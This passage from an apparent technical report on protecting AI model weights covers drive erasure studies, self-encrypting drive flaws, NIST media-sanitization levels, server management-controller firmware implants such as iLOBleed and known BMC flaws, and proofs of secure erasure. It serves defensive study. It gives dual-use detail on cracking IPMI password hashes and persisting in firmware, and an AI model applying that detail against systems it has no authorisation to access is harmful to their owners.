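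Overwriting the entire drive worked better than theory suggests. Two passes were enough to remove the data from most of the eight drives that did not encrypt, probably because writing so much new data forced the controller to reuse nearly every block. But one drive still held about 1 GB of the original data after 20 passes, and on another, a four-pass method based on a US military standard left one piece of the test pattern behind. Results also depended on the drive's earlier use, which an operator usually can't reconstruct.

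None of the 13 published methods the researchers tried for erasing single files worked. These methods overwrite a file repeatedly and then delete it, but the researchers still recovered between 4 and 75 percent of the contents from ordinary solid-state drives. Overwriting all of one drive's free space 100 times still left at least 79 percent of the contents. This matters when an operator wants to remove one model from a cache that several teams share and keep the rest. The researchers also put seven flash chips in a degausser, which uses a strong magnet to destroy hard disks, and it had no effect on any of them.

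A test of twelve drives from 2011 can't establish how often current server drives fail to erase, and the erase commands have changed since. The researchers also concluded that manufacturers make mistakes, so each implementation has to be tested before anyone relies on it. That conclusion is more likely to still apply.

They also proposed a repair for the single-file problem. The controller would "scrub" an old page by changing its remaining ones to zeros, which doesn't require erasing the whole block. On chips that store one bit per cell, this caused no errors. On chips that store two, scrubbing a page always corrupted a second page that shared the same cells, so the controller would have to move that page's data first. Ahn and Lee (2022) cite a 2020 study by Hasan and colleagues showing that an attacker can partly recover scrubbed data. They also expect the amount of old data in unreachable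 blocks to grow as manufacturers pack cells more densely.

### Self-encrypting drives

If a drive encrypts its data, leftover pages are useless without the key. In *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), Meijer and van Gastel examined how well drives protect that key by reverse-engineering the firmware of nine models from three manufacturers that together made roughly 60 percent of the solid-state drives sold between 2014 and 2018. They assumed that a thief has the switched-off drive and that the owner refuses to give up the password.

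A self-encrypting drive encrypts data with an internal key even if the owner never sets a password. If the owner does set one, the drive should encrypt that key so that only the password can decrypt it. The Crucial MX100 only checked whether the password was correct, then used a data key it could read without the password. After Meijer and van Gastel altered the check in the drive's working memory, any password unlocked the drive. The later MX300 did protect its key with the password, but when Windows set up the encryption, the drive also stored a copy of the key protected only by a blank password.

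Meijer and van Gastel judged five of the nine models compromised and a sixth probably compromised. Two others were compromised only under some settings, and they thought the last was probably safe. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, made the problem worse because by default it relied on a drive's built-in encryption, where available, instead of its own.

These tests covered locking, not erasing, and a drive that protects its key badly can still erase its data properly by destroying that key. But the Samsung 840 EVO had a flaw that could also affect cryptographic erase. It stored its key data in flash and moved it around to spread the wear, like any other data. After an owner set a password, the old unprotected copy of the key sometimes stayed on the chip, and the researchers recovered one. If a drive replaced its key during an erase but left the old one in a spare block, the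 supposedly erased data would still be readable.

Samsung's drive moved the key data in only about one in 20 updates, and a week or so of office use would overwrite the old copy, so Meijer and van Gastel called the attack mostly theoretical. But that overwriting won't happen if an operator erases a drive and then takes it out of service. Drives can be designed to avoid this fault. Samsung told the researchers that from the next model on, its drives stored key data in a fixed place. The SanDisk X600 cleaned up old copies whenever it removed its unprotected key, but not when the owner only changed a password.

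Crucial issued new firmware for all affected drives, according to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*, while Samsung updated its portable drives and advised owners of its EVO models to use software encryption. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, listed Western Digital as affected. Seagate told CERT/CC that its self-encrypting drives had certified protections against these threats. That is the company's own statement, but the nine models were consumer products, and drives built for servers may do better.

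Meijer and van Gastel recommended encrypting with software on the host, preferably software that outsiders can inspect. The drive then never receives the unencrypted data or the key. For remote wiping, this lets the operator keep the key outside the machine it may have to wipe.

### What NIST's guideline accepts

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88) is the usual reference for erasing media. Revision 2, published on 26 September 2025, replaced a version from 2014. It defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so the right method depends on who might try to recover the data.

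Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the draft that NIST released for comment that July, describe three levels:

| Level | What it should withstand | Examples | Can the drive be reused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Simple recovery through the drive's normal interface | Overwriting, factory reset | Yes |
| Purge | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Dedicated sanitize commands, including block erase and cryptographic erase | Usually |
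| Destroy | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Melting, incinerating, disintegrating | No |

Clearing works through the drive's normal interface, which a laboratory bypasses, so it is too weak for model weights that a state might want. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that users who overwrite flash drives as if they were hard disks may be exposing their data. They advise against the old practice of overwriting many times with special patterns and recommend purging or destroying the drive instead.

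They warn that shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable. Shredding and pulverising also become doubtful as data gets denser, and they would use these methods only for the least sensitive data. An operator that has removed a drive from a suspect node and wants to be certain the data is gone should therefore melt or burn the drive.

The final version leaves most technical detail to other standards, chiefly IEEE 2883, or to specifications from the US National Security Agency. NIST made an exception for cryptographic erase because it applies to every kind of encrypted storage. The revision lets operators perform it by destroying more types of key, cites an international standard for wiping the key, and sets out when operators may rely on keys managed outside the drive, as in software encryption with a separate key server.

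BitRaser, which sells erasure software, summarises two conditions in the final text. The owner must have encrypted all the sensitive data, and the encryption strength must be at least 128 bits. Flash makes the first condition harder to meet. If staff copied the weights to the cache before they switched on software encryption, old unencrypted pages may survive in the spare blocks, and destroying the key does not affect them.

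A laboratory that rents cloud storage may have to rely on cryptographic erase. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that cloud customers have no direct access to the physical drives, so this may be the only way to purge them. They want organisations to understand this before storing anything sensitive there.

### What stays in an accelerator's memory

Erasing a node's drives doesn't affect the decrypted weights in its accelerators' memory. Chandramouli and Hibbard count random access memory as a storage medium but suggest that most organisations concentrate on media that keep their contents without power. That makes sense for equipment being sent for recycling, but it isn't enough when an operator wipes a suspect node or a cloud provider passes an accelerator from one customer to the next, because the memory may never lose power.

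When a program ends, the system marks its memory as free but doesn't change the contents. Any model weights stay there until something overwrites them or the power goes off, so the next program may be able to read them unless the driver or the accelerator's firmware clears the memory first.

An operator needs to know when a vendor's clearing routine runs and which memories it clears. A routine that runs when a job finishes normally may not run after a crash. One that clears the main memory may skip the small, fast memories on the chip, which hold only fragments of a model but may also hold the data it was working on. Confidential mode on NVIDIA's H100 leaves the weights in memory unencrypted, so anything left there after the protection ends would be readable.

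The San Diego method would also work on accelerator memory, and would cost less. The operator runs a program that fills the memory with a known pattern and then ends or deliberately crashes. A second program counts how much of the pattern it can still find. This is a better check than the same test on a drive, because programs can address nearly all of an accelerator's memory directly and no controller makes spare copies. The test should be part of accepting a new driver version, since an update could change whether the memory is cleared.

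Cutting the power is the simplest way to clear this memory. The contents take a little while to fade, so the operator should leave the node off for a few minutes. A compromised management controller could ignore the order to shut off the power and report that it is off. Staff can avoid this by cutting the power at a rack power strip that they control over a separate network.

### Checking a drive that reports on itself

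After an erase, the host can read back every address to check for remaining data. This check would have exposed the drive that reported a successful erase in 2011 but kept all its data. It can't find old pages in spare blocks, because only the drive's controller can access every block. And if an intruder has replaced the controller's firmware, which the next section covers, the new firmware can return zeros for every address while leaving the data in place.

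Ahn and Lee (2022) point out that such an intruder could also read the hidden blocks through the controller, without removing a chip and even over a network. They propose checking an erase by comparing a block's contents with the original data, bit by bit. Because drives correct small errors automatically, an erase passes only if the check finds more wrong bits than the error correction could repair. This is a sensible test for manufacturers to build in, but on a suspect drive, the component that runs it would again be in doubt.

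Someone who takes an encrypting drive apart sees what looks like random data, whether or not the drive has destroyed its key. Wei and colleagues considered it "unduly optimistic" to assume that manufacturers would wipe keys correctly, given the bugs in their other erase commands. They favoured a method called SAFE ("Scramble and Finally Erase" in Wei and Swanson's 2012 talk, *Challenges in Reliably Sanitizing Solid State Disks*). The drive destroys its key, erases every block and then stops in a state that lets an inspector take it apart and confirm that the blocks are empty. This inspection proves that the blocks were erased but not that the key was destroyed.

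NIST's revision gives these checks more weight. Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure company Blancco, explains that the revision separates verification, which confirms that the command completed, from validation, which checks whether the data is gone. The San Diego drive that reported success would have passed verification but failed validation.

An operator can check that erase commands work by testing a sample of drives. A firmware bug affects every drive with the same model and firmware version, so taking apart one or two of each before buying thousands should catch most bugs like those from 2011. Sampling doesn't help against deliberate tampering, because the sample would almost certainly miss the one drive the contractor had altered. Cryptographers have designed protocols in which a remote machine must prove it has overwritten its memory, and a later section covers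 what these protocols can establish.

### Destroying the key to a model's weights

Suppose the operator keeps a 1,000 GB model in the cache of the DGX B200 that the contractor visited. Software on the host encrypted the file with a 256-bit (32-byte) key before writing it. The host fetches the key from a key server in another building whenever a job starts. The operator destroys the key on the server.

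Destroying the only copy of the encryption key makes the file unreadable, along with the old pages in spare blocks and the data on any cache drive a contractor has taken. This doesn't depend on a drive's controller working properly. Even with a 128-bit key, the minimum length, an attacker who could try a billion billion keys every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

The server's copy of the key wasn't the only one, because the node was running. The host normally keeps the key in its main memory while it needs to read the file, and the accelerators hold the decrypted weights. Destroying the key on the server affects neither, so the operator also has to cut the power. If the contractor has unplugged the network and left the node running, the model keeps working. An expiring key might eventually stop the host from reading the file again, but it would not by itself clear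 weights that are already loaded.

The rest depends on what the contractor took before the wipe:

| What the contractor copied or took | What they have after the operator destroys the key and cuts the power |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| A cache drive or the encrypted file | Unreadable data |
| The key alone | Nothing yet, but any encrypted copy they get later will open |
| The key and the encrypted file | The full model |
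| The decrypted weights | The full model |

Copying the key takes a fraction of a second, and the key is short enough to write on a scrap of paper. Copying the decrypted weights is harder but possible. The contractor would need to copy about 830 MB a second to move 1,000 GB in twenty minutes, which a fast portable drive can handle. They would also need enough control of the host to read the weights, which physical access alone doesn't necessarily provide.

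The operator usually can't tell which row of the table applies. If the contractor may have the key, destroying the operator's own copy isn't enough to protect the encrypted data in the node, so the operator should still erase the drives or remove and destroy them. It also has to erase any backups of the key server.

The stolen key also decrypts every other copy of the model that the operator encrypted with it, including those in other nodes and regions. If each node had its own key, the contractor's stolen key would decrypt only the drives of the machine they visited, and the operator could destroy that key without interrupting the rest of the cluster.

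## Malicious firmware that survives a wipe

Destroying the key protects the weights already on a node, but the operator will usually want to use the machine again. If the contractor left malicious code in the server's firmware, erasing every drive will not remove it, and the next model will be at risk as soon as the operator loads it.

### Why a reinstallation leaves firmware alone

A reinstallation writes a new operating system to the host's drives, but it never touches the separate flash chip where the management controller keeps its software, settings and accounts. HD Moore, co-founder of the network-scanning company runZero, has worked on the security of these controllers since 2013. In *Lights Out*, his slides for the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) points out that replacing the drives doesn't help either, because it leaves the flash chip in place. A firmware update might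 help, but administrators normally check whether it worked by reading the version number that the controller itself displays.

The controller runs on standby power whenever the server is plugged in, so switching off the host doesn't stop it. Disconnecting the mains does, but when the power comes back, the controller starts from the same chip before the host has run any code.

A malicious controller can get back into a freshly installed host in several ways, including presenting its own startup disk or sending keystrokes through a virtual keyboard. Dell's controllers supply small virtual disks at startup, and the host runs code from them before the operating system loads. On one generation of servers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), the controller can read and write part of the host's main memory. Researchers used this access in 2019 to recover encryption keys from a locked machine infected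 with the NotPetya malware. An intruder might use it to read the key that decrypts a model's weights, because the host holds that key in memory while loading them.

Light Blue Touchpaper's blog post *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* explains that the controller can also interfere with a remote reinstallation, because the controller carries it out. The post discusses a disputed allegation that someone added chips to Supermicro boards at the factory, but this point holds even if the allegation is false.

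An intruder can also reach the controller without using the management network. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products, explains that programs on the host can send the controller commands over internal channels that require no login. Only the controller's check of the manufacturer's signature then blocks malicious firmware, and some controllers don't check. Two common controller chips, the AST2400 and AST2500, also had hardware connections that let the host reach the controller's memory directly. Cloudflare, which runs a large network of servers, noted that an attacker might be able to rewrite the controller's firmware this way. A hacker who broke into the operating system may therefore have installed malicious controller firmware, which would remain after a reinstallation that appears to fix the problem.

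Attackers can also get in through altered parts. Network cards, power supplies and accelerators share an internal connection with the controller, which requests identifying information from each part. Moore found that nothing on this connection authenticates the parts, and that the code reading their replies has memory errors. A contractor with a few minutes and an altered network card might be able to compromise the controller without touching it.

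### iLOBleed

On 28 December 2021, the Tehran security firm Amnpardaz reported finding a malicious program, known as iLOBleed, in the Integrated Lights-Out (iLO) management controllers of HPE servers. The victims were Iranian organisations, and the firm had been investigating such incidents since 2020 (The Record, *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*).

The attackers had disguised the program as a module of the controller's firmware. It gave them full control of the server, but they seem to have used it only to erase the drives. They set it to repeat the erasure at intervals. Amnpardaz guessed that they wanted to destroy the data again after an administrator reinstalled the operating system. An organisation that followed this normal recovery procedure would have had a working server only until the next erasure.

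The program also blocked firmware updates. When an administrator tried to install one, the program displayed the expected messages, wrote the expected log entries and showed the new version number in the web console. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* quotes Amnpardaz as saying that "no upgrade has been performed". This resembles the contractor example, in which a tampered controller reports a successful wipe without erasing the drives.

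The attackers made one visible mistake. HPE had redesigned the controller's login page between versions 2.30 and 2.55, but an infected controller that reported version 2.55 still showed the older page. Amnpardaz recommended checking for this mismatch but warned that the attackers could correct it.

HPE (2022) told customers that the flaw behind iLOBleed affected only iLO 4, the fourth generation of its controller, and that it had issued a fix in 2017. *Subverting your server through its BMC* (Gazet, Perigaud and Czarny, 2018), a study by French researchers published before anyone reported iLOBleed, describes a critical flaw in the iLO 4 web server that let an attacker skip the login and run code. The researchers then examined the update mechanism to find out how an attacker could stay in the firmware long term.

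An Amnpardaz employee disputed HPE's reassurance in a thread on HPE's customer forum, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022). The employee wrote that updating an infected server achieves nothing because the malware fakes the update. Even a clean server that has been updated is still vulnerable, because an attacker can install an old version, exploit its flaw, plant the malware and then restore the new version. The employee also said that Amnpardaz had seen attacks on the firmware of fully patched servers from other generations, though it had found the persistent malware only in iLO 4.

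HPE and the employee can both be right, because HPE described which versions contain the flaw and the employee described what an attacker can do with a server that accepts old versions. The employee's point matters more to an operator, because it means a current version number is weak evidence that a controller is clean.

Amnpardaz didn't name the victims, nobody has publicly identified the attackers, and it is unclear how they first got in. Most of what is publicly known comes from this one firm, although HPE accepted its report as genuine and issued guidance. The firm thought the cost of such malware pointed to a very capable group, and called using it to destroy data "a blatant mistake" because that made discovery more likely. Administrators would have much less reason to look for a program that only copied keys.

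### A rented server that kept its altered firmware

Many cloud providers rent out whole physical servers, a service called bare-metal cloud, and clean each server between customers. In 2018, Eclypsium tested that cleaning on servers rented from SoftLayer, a hosting company owned by IBM.

The researchers chose a data centre that seemed to have few machines of one type, to improve their chances of getting the same one twice. They rented a server with a Supermicro controller, recorded its serial numbers and confirmed that it had the latest firmware. They then changed a single bit of that firmware, inside a comment in a text file, which did not affect how the controller worked. They installed the altered version with an ordinary update tool and created an extra administrator account on the controller.

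Eclypsium researchers rented a server from IBM, changed one bit in the firmware of its management controller, and added an extra account to the controller. After returning the server, they rented others from a different account until they got the same machine back. IBM's cleaning had removed the extra account but not the altered bit. The controller's logs also remained, so a new customer could learn something about the previous one. The controller's main password hadn't changed, so a former customer might have been able to log in to the next customer's machine.

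The researchers changed a comment rather than planting working malware, but the experiment still shows that the controller accepted firmware its manufacturer hadn't made and that IBM's cleaning process didn't replace it. An attacker could have put malicious code in the same place, as long as it fit on the chip. The test covered one server in one data centre, so it doesn't show how many others IBM handled this way. An attacker also wouldn't normally be able to choose the server's next customer.

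Eclypsium reported the problem in September 2018, and IBM responded publicly on 25 February 2019, the day before the researchers published. In an alert quoted by SC Media, IBM said it was rewriting the firmware of every controller before giving a server to another customer, even those already reporting the latest version. IBM had found no sign of malicious use and rated the problem low severity, partly because the controller's "limited processing power and memory" make such attacks difficult. It also said each customer's controllers were on a private network.

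Eclypsium rated the same problem 9.3 out of 10, replying that the controller has continual access to the host's files and memory and can send data out over a network. For AI hardware, the risk depends on what the attacker wants to steal. Copying a 1,000 GB model over a one-gigabit link takes more than two hours at full speed, and a small controller would probably be much slower. A 32-byte key fits in a single network packet, so the limited processing power IBM cited does almost nothing to protect it.

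According to Tech Monitor, Eclypsium said it still had unauthorised access to a server in IBM's cloud on the morning of 26 February. That may only mean that IBM hadn't reached that machine yet. A more lasting concern is that if a provider rewrites the firmware by having the controller update itself, malware like iLOBleed can fake the result.

Customers can sometimes reach the controller through the provider's own software. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a program cloud operators use to hand out physical servers, that let users with permission to set up a server also send raw commands to its controller. Providers of rented accelerators face the same risk. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* points out that thousands of their servers may share a management network, so an attacker could use one compromised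 controller to reach others.

### Flaws that researchers have found since

The 18 flaws and nine exploits described earlier come from NVIDIA's research on firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. The research dates to 2023, according to Moore's slides. NVIDIA reports that one flaw let an attacker run code during a login attempt, before the controller had checked the password. The firmware also encrypted its stored passwords but kept the encryption keys beside them, and it lacked several protections against memory errors that are standard in modern software.

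Attackers have exploited a different flaw in AMI's firmware, which has the maximum severity rating of 10 and lets them get past the login by faking one line of a web request. Goodin (2025), in *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, reported a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that hackers were using it. CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025. The listing is good evidence that attackers broke into controllers, but not that they left code in the firmware afterwards. Fixes can be slow to arrive because AMI sells firmware to hardware makers, and customers have to wait for their own maker's version. Maruccia, in *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk*, warns that a given maker may not have released one.

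In 2025, the firmware security company Binarly reported two flaws in how Supermicro's controllers check firmware updates. The flaws could let someone with administrator access to a controller install altered firmware that passes as genuine. Binarly found them while examining the rest of the code after Supermicro had patched an earlier flaw. Binarly's Alex Matrosov said both flaws offered "unprecedented persistence power", including in AI data centres, according to Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*. Someone with the right equipment can still rewrite the chip, so "unremovable" is a fair description only for an operator limited to remote access.

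In August 2026, Moore presented research that covers far more products. He counted 123 confirmed flaws in 35 draft advisories across eight vendors. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists HPE, Dell, Supermicro, AMI and the open-source project OpenBMC among the affected makers. Moore used language models to take apart 282 firmware versions, using 38 billion tokens (the units of text the models process) in one month, and confirmed some results on nine physical servers. Attackers could search for flaws the same way.

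Kerner reports in *Out of band, out of mind* that most of the flaws had no patch when Moore presented them. Before this work, an intruder could get into about 12 percent of controllers on internal networks without cracking a password, and the new flaws raised that to about one in three. The figures come from runZero's customers, who may not be typical, and the company sells a product that finds such machines. Kerner also lists NVIDIA's BlueField among the products built on OpenBMC. The DGX B200 has two BlueField-3 cards, so its owner should check whether the flaws apply, though the research doesn't establish that they do. In *Lights Out*, a runZero author who signs as todb (2026) disclosed critical OpenBMC flaws on 15 September, including a login bypass.

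### Passwords that the controller gives away

An attacker may not need a new flaw. IPMI 2.0, a server management protocol from 2004, requires the controller to send anyone who tries to log in a code computed from the account's password:

a = HMAC(password, session values)

Here HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The attacker knows the session values and the answer a, and tries one password after another on their own computer until the result matches a. The controller receives only one login attempt, so it cannot block the guessing.

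*Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet, 24,650 of which gave out a password hash. Moore's separate scan found a similar number, 24,129. Lava judged that about a third of the hashes could be cracked using public word lists or predictable factory password formats.

Supermicro prints a unique factory password of ten capital letters on each server. That gives 26^10, or about 141 trillion, possibilities, and the eight GPUs in a single AI compute node could try them all in about an hour. Lava tested two servers at a US company that rents out GPU machines, with the company's published permission, and recovered both passwords. The company closed the exposure after Lava reported it.

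A recovered password is enough to reinstall or erase a server through normal commands, and it gives an intruder a starting point for planting malicious firmware. Criminals used this kind of access to spread the JungleSec ransomware through management controllers in 2018. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reports 7,799 HPE controllers on the public internet, 44 of which showed signs of ransomware on the login page. A changed login page proves that somebody got in, but not that they altered the firmware.

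| Case | What researchers or victims found | Seen in real attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| iLOBleed | Program in the controller's firmware that faked updates and wiped drives | Yes, in Iran from 2020 |
| IBM cloud server | Altered firmware stayed after the server changed hands | IBM found no sign of it |
| NVIDIA's review | Nine working exploits against AMI firmware | No, laboratory work |
| AMI flaw listed by CISA | Login bypass giving control of the controller | Yes, though the listing doesn't establish altered firmware |
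| Supermicro flaws of 2025 | Altered firmware can pass the update check | No, laboratory work |
| Moore's research | 123 flaws across eight vendors | No, laboratory work and scans |
| Ransom notes on login pages | Someone changed what the controller displays | Yes, but not proof of altered firmware |

iLOBleed is the only well-documented case of attackers leaving code in a controller's firmware. Such implants may be rare, or they may be common but go unnoticed because few organisations have tools that look inside the controller.

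### Signed firmware

The first defence is to make the controller reject firmware that its manufacturer didn't make. The manufacturer computes a short digest of the firmware file F and signs it with a private key. The controller has the matching public key and accepts the file only if the signature fits:

signature = Sign(private key, H(F))

accept F only if Verify(public key, H(F), signature) succeeds

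Changing one bit of F changes the digest H(F), so the signature no longer fits. This would have stopped Eclypsium's altered comment.

Flaws in the code that performs the check can defeat it, as Binarly's findings show. The check also runs only during normal updates, so someone can bypass it by writing to the flash chip directly, with a hardware programmer or through the kind of internal connection that worried Cloudflare. If the controller is already compromised, the malicious code can skip the check or fake the whole update.

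### A root of trust that checks and restores

A controller can also check its firmware every time it starts. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018) organises this kind of defence around protection, detection and recovery. Protection allows only authenticated updates to change the firmware. Detection uses a root of trust to identify changes made despite that protection. Recovery restores a good copy, for example from a protected backup.

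*HPE iLO 5 security* (Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny, 2021) describes five stages in the start sequence of iLO 5, HPE's fifth-generation controller. The sequence begins with code built into the chip, which nobody can rewrite, followed by two small loading programs, the core of the operating system, and finally the applications. Each stage is supposed to verify the next before running it. If malicious code replaced the applications, the operating system's core should detect the change and not start them.

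The same group of researchers defeated this sequence. Airbus Seclab's *ilo4_toolbox* describes a logic error in the part of the operating system's core that checks the applications. The researchers used this error to install modified firmware that changed a greeting message, a harmless demonstration like Eclypsium's. The code built into the chip was sound, but the error in a later stage broke the chain. HPE could fix this error with an update. A mistake in the built-in code would be much worse, because fixing it would require a new chip.

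Even a flawless start-up check leaves gaps. It runs only when the controller starts, and a controller may run for months. An operator can rerun the check by restarting the controller with a command, but a compromised controller could fake the restart, so disconnecting the mains is more reliable. The check normally covers firmware but not settings, so an intruder's administrator account can remain on a controller whose firmware is genuine. If the genuine firmware has a flaw, the intruder can exploit it again after every restart. A server's drives, power supplies and network cards also have their own firmware, which the check may not cover.

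### Old versions with valid signatures

The Amnpardaz employee's example involves a genuine old version, with a valid signature and a known flaw. To block it, the controller needs a second condition, such as a minimum version number that it stores where an attacker can't lower it:

accept F only if the signature is valid and version(F) ≥ minimum version

According to the employee, HPE's Gen10 servers, which have iLO 5, offered such a setting, but owners had to turn it on themselves, and older servers had no equivalent. An operator who buys from several makers has to check this for each one.

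Downgrade protection can't stop an attack on a flaw still present in the latest version. It also prevents operators from going back to an older version when a new one causes faults. In a cluster of 5,000 nodes, a faulty update that can't be reversed could be expensive, so some operators will be tempted to leave the protection off.

### A separate management network

Security agencies and server makers agree that controllers should not be exposed to the internet. An operator can put them on a separate network, let administrators in only through a secure connection, and divide the network so that one controller can't reach the others. This blocks most outside attackers, including all who rely on the password hashes that IPMI exposes. Kerner also recommends disabling IPMI where possible and using Redfish, a newer standard, instead.

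The separation can be hard to maintain because many servers have one network port that the host and the controller share. Kerner explains that if the controller's settings reset, it may request an address on whatever network that port is connected to. An operator can avoid this by buying servers with a dedicated management port and regularly checking for controllers on the wrong network.

Separation also doesn't stop malicious software on the host from using the internal channels, although an operator can disable some of them. Administrators' workstations still have to reach the controllers, so an intruder who takes over a workstation can reach them too. Separation doesn't remove code already in the firmware either, though it can make it harder for that code to contact the attacker.

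### Rewriting the chips by hand

A technician at the rack can check a controller without relying on anything it reports. They disconnect the server, attach a device called a programmer to the flash chip, copy the contents and compare them with the manufacturer's version. Then they write a clean copy to the chip or replace it. If the chip isn't in a socket, they have to clip onto it or unsolder it. iLOBleed's fake messages wouldn't interfere with this check because the malicious code isn't running.

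The comparison needs a reliable copy of the original firmware, which some manufacturers may not provide. Settings and logs differ from machine to machine, so not every difference is suspicious. The method is practical only for chips a technician can reach, which rules out firmware inside a processor's or accelerator's package.

A clean chip also doesn't undo any changes the contractor made to other hardware. A tampered network card can attack the controller again even after rewriting the controller's flash. Replacing whole boards removes more of the possible tampering, provided the operator trusts the supplier of the new boards.

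If rewriting the firmware takes one hour of labour per node, a cluster of 5,000 nodes takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's full-time work. An operator can do this for a few suspect machines, but would probably accept a weaker check for the whole cluster.

### When to discard the machine

Whether to clean or replace a node depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that malicious code or hardware remains after cleaning, L the loss if it does, and C the extra cost of replacing the machine instead of cleaning it. If the replacement is sound, replacing is cheaper on average when

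p × L > C

Kerner reports that some of the servers in Moore's research carry about $1 million of GPU hardware. If replacing such a node costs $1 million and the theft of the next model would cost its developer $1 billion, replacement makes sense when the chance that an implant remains is above one in a thousand. If the node only runs work whose loss would cost $10 million, the threshold rises to one in ten.

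Nobody can measure p, but an operator can judge whether it is probably above or below a threshold. It is low if an ordinary criminal got in over the network, the controller has a working root of trust and the contents of its flash chip match the manufacturer's copy. It is much higher if a capable state may have had someone alone with the open server. No available check covers every chip, so a threshold of one in a thousand is then very hard to meet. If the node will hold a frontier model's weights, the sound choice in that case is to retire it from that work permanently.

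Replacing hardware gets expensive quickly because more than one machine is usually suspect. If the contractor could also have reached twenty other nodes through a switch, replacing them would cost about $20 million more, and the operator would have to wait for new accelerators. Replacing 5,000 nodes would cost about $5 billion, which almost no operator could accept. An operator can limit how many machines it has to write off by dividing the management network into small segments and logging who opens which rack, but it has to do both before an incident.

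The operator can move retired nodes to an isolated network and use them for work that involves no secrets, such as tests on public models. These nodes shouldn't share a management network with protected nodes, and administrators shouldn't use the same passwords for both.

Selling the machine is the worst option because the buyer would also get the implant, much as IBM's next customer would have received Eclypsium's altered firmware. An operator with no safe use for the node should destroy the drives and every other part that stores data or firmware, including the accelerators, even though they are the most valuable part of the machine.

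## Proofs that a remote machine has erased its memory

Few operators can afford to scrap every suspect node, so they need a way to tell whether a wipe worked. A success message from the node is unreliable if an intruder may control it. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik proposed a test that a compromised machine can pass only by overwriting its memory. They called it a proof of secure erasure and designed it for cheap devices such as wireless sensors, which usually have no security chip.

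### Leaving no room for hidden code

A machine that can store n bits and has to hold n bits of random data has no space left for anything else. A trusted computer, called the verifier, uses this in four steps:

1. The verifier generates n random bits, enough to fill all of the machine's writable memory, and sends them.
2. The machine writes them over everything it holds, including its operating system and any malicious code.
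3. The machine reads the bits back and returns them.
4. If they match, the verifier sends fresh software, and the machine installs it over the random data.

A small program in read-only memory receives and returns the data, because nothing else survives step 2. The verifier makes sure that no malicious code can be left, without ever looking for it.

Suppose malicious code cheats by keeping s bits for itself. It then has n − s bits in which to record the random data, so its memory can be in at most 2^(n−s) different states, and each state leads to one answer. The verifier chose among 2^n equally likely strings, so

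chance of cheating ≤ 2^(n−s) / 2^n = 2^(−s)

For code that keeps back just 16 bytes (128 bits), the chance is about 3 in 10^39. The bound holds however fast the machine is, because the limit is on storage and random data can't be compressed.

### A shorter answer

Returning the whole memory doubles the traffic, so Perito and Tsudik looked for a short answer that still needs all the data. An ordinary digest doesn't work, because the machine could compute it piece by piece as the data arrives and store almost nothing. They used a keyed checksum instead, with the last k random bits as the key:

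answer = MAC(K, R₁ … Rₙ₋ₖ), where K = Rₙ₋ₖ₊₁ … Rₙ

The machine can't start calculating until the final bits arrive, so it must store all the earlier ones. The guarantee is now slightly weaker because it depends on the strength of the checksum.

The verifier can save more work by asking for a checksum of only t randomly chosen blocks. If malicious code occupies a share f of the blocks, the chance of catching it is

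1 − (1 − f)^t

Perito and Tsudik give an example in which a device is missing 1 percent of 5,120 blocks and the verifier checks 512. They put the chance of detection at 99.94 percent, but their formula gives about 99.4 percent, so the device would escape detection about ten times as often as they state.

The verifier can also avoid sending the new software separately. It encrypts the software, which makes it look random, and uses the result to fill the machine's memory. Once the machine has passed the test, the verifier sends the decryption key.

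In a test on a MicaZ, a wireless sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds and computing the checksum took 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the function.

### What has to be true

The verifier has to know the total size of the machine's writable memory. If the machine has a spare chip that the verifier doesn't know about, malicious code can stay there and pass the test every time, regardless of the formula's result.

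These proofs work only if nobody has changed the hardware and the read-only program is genuine and out of malware's reach. Perito and Tsudik remark that it would be easy to prove such checks impossible against an attacker who has changed the hardware. Some memory has to stay free for the calculation, and they suggest including its contents in the checksum, because the verifier can predict them.

The assumption that later researchers worked hardest to remove is that the machine gets no outside help during the test.

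### How a helper defeats the test

A node with 1 MB of malicious code and a hidden link to another computer can return the correct checksum without erasing the code. When the random data arrives, the node stores all but 1 MB of it and sends the rest to the other computer. It then fetches the missing piece back when it calculates the checksum.

The link doesn't have to be fast. The Raspberry Pi that criminals planted in a bank had a 4G modem. At 20 megabits a second, a modem like that moves 1 MB in 0.4 seconds, a delay nobody would notice in a test that lasts minutes.

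Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming the radio so that a sensor could communicate only with the verifier. In *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, Trujillo-Rasua (2019) objected that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal in some radio bands. He proposed requiring a minimum distance between the attacker and the verifier instead. Using a formal model that treats messages as symbols, he proved that no protocol can succeed if the attacker may be at any distance from the verifier, but that one exists for any minimum distance above zero.

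Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, and a signal must travel to a helper and back. A verifier that requires an answer within one microsecond therefore rules out any helper more than 150 metres away. However, Trujillo-Rasua's model could not give the probability that a cheat would succeed against a real device.

### Timed questions

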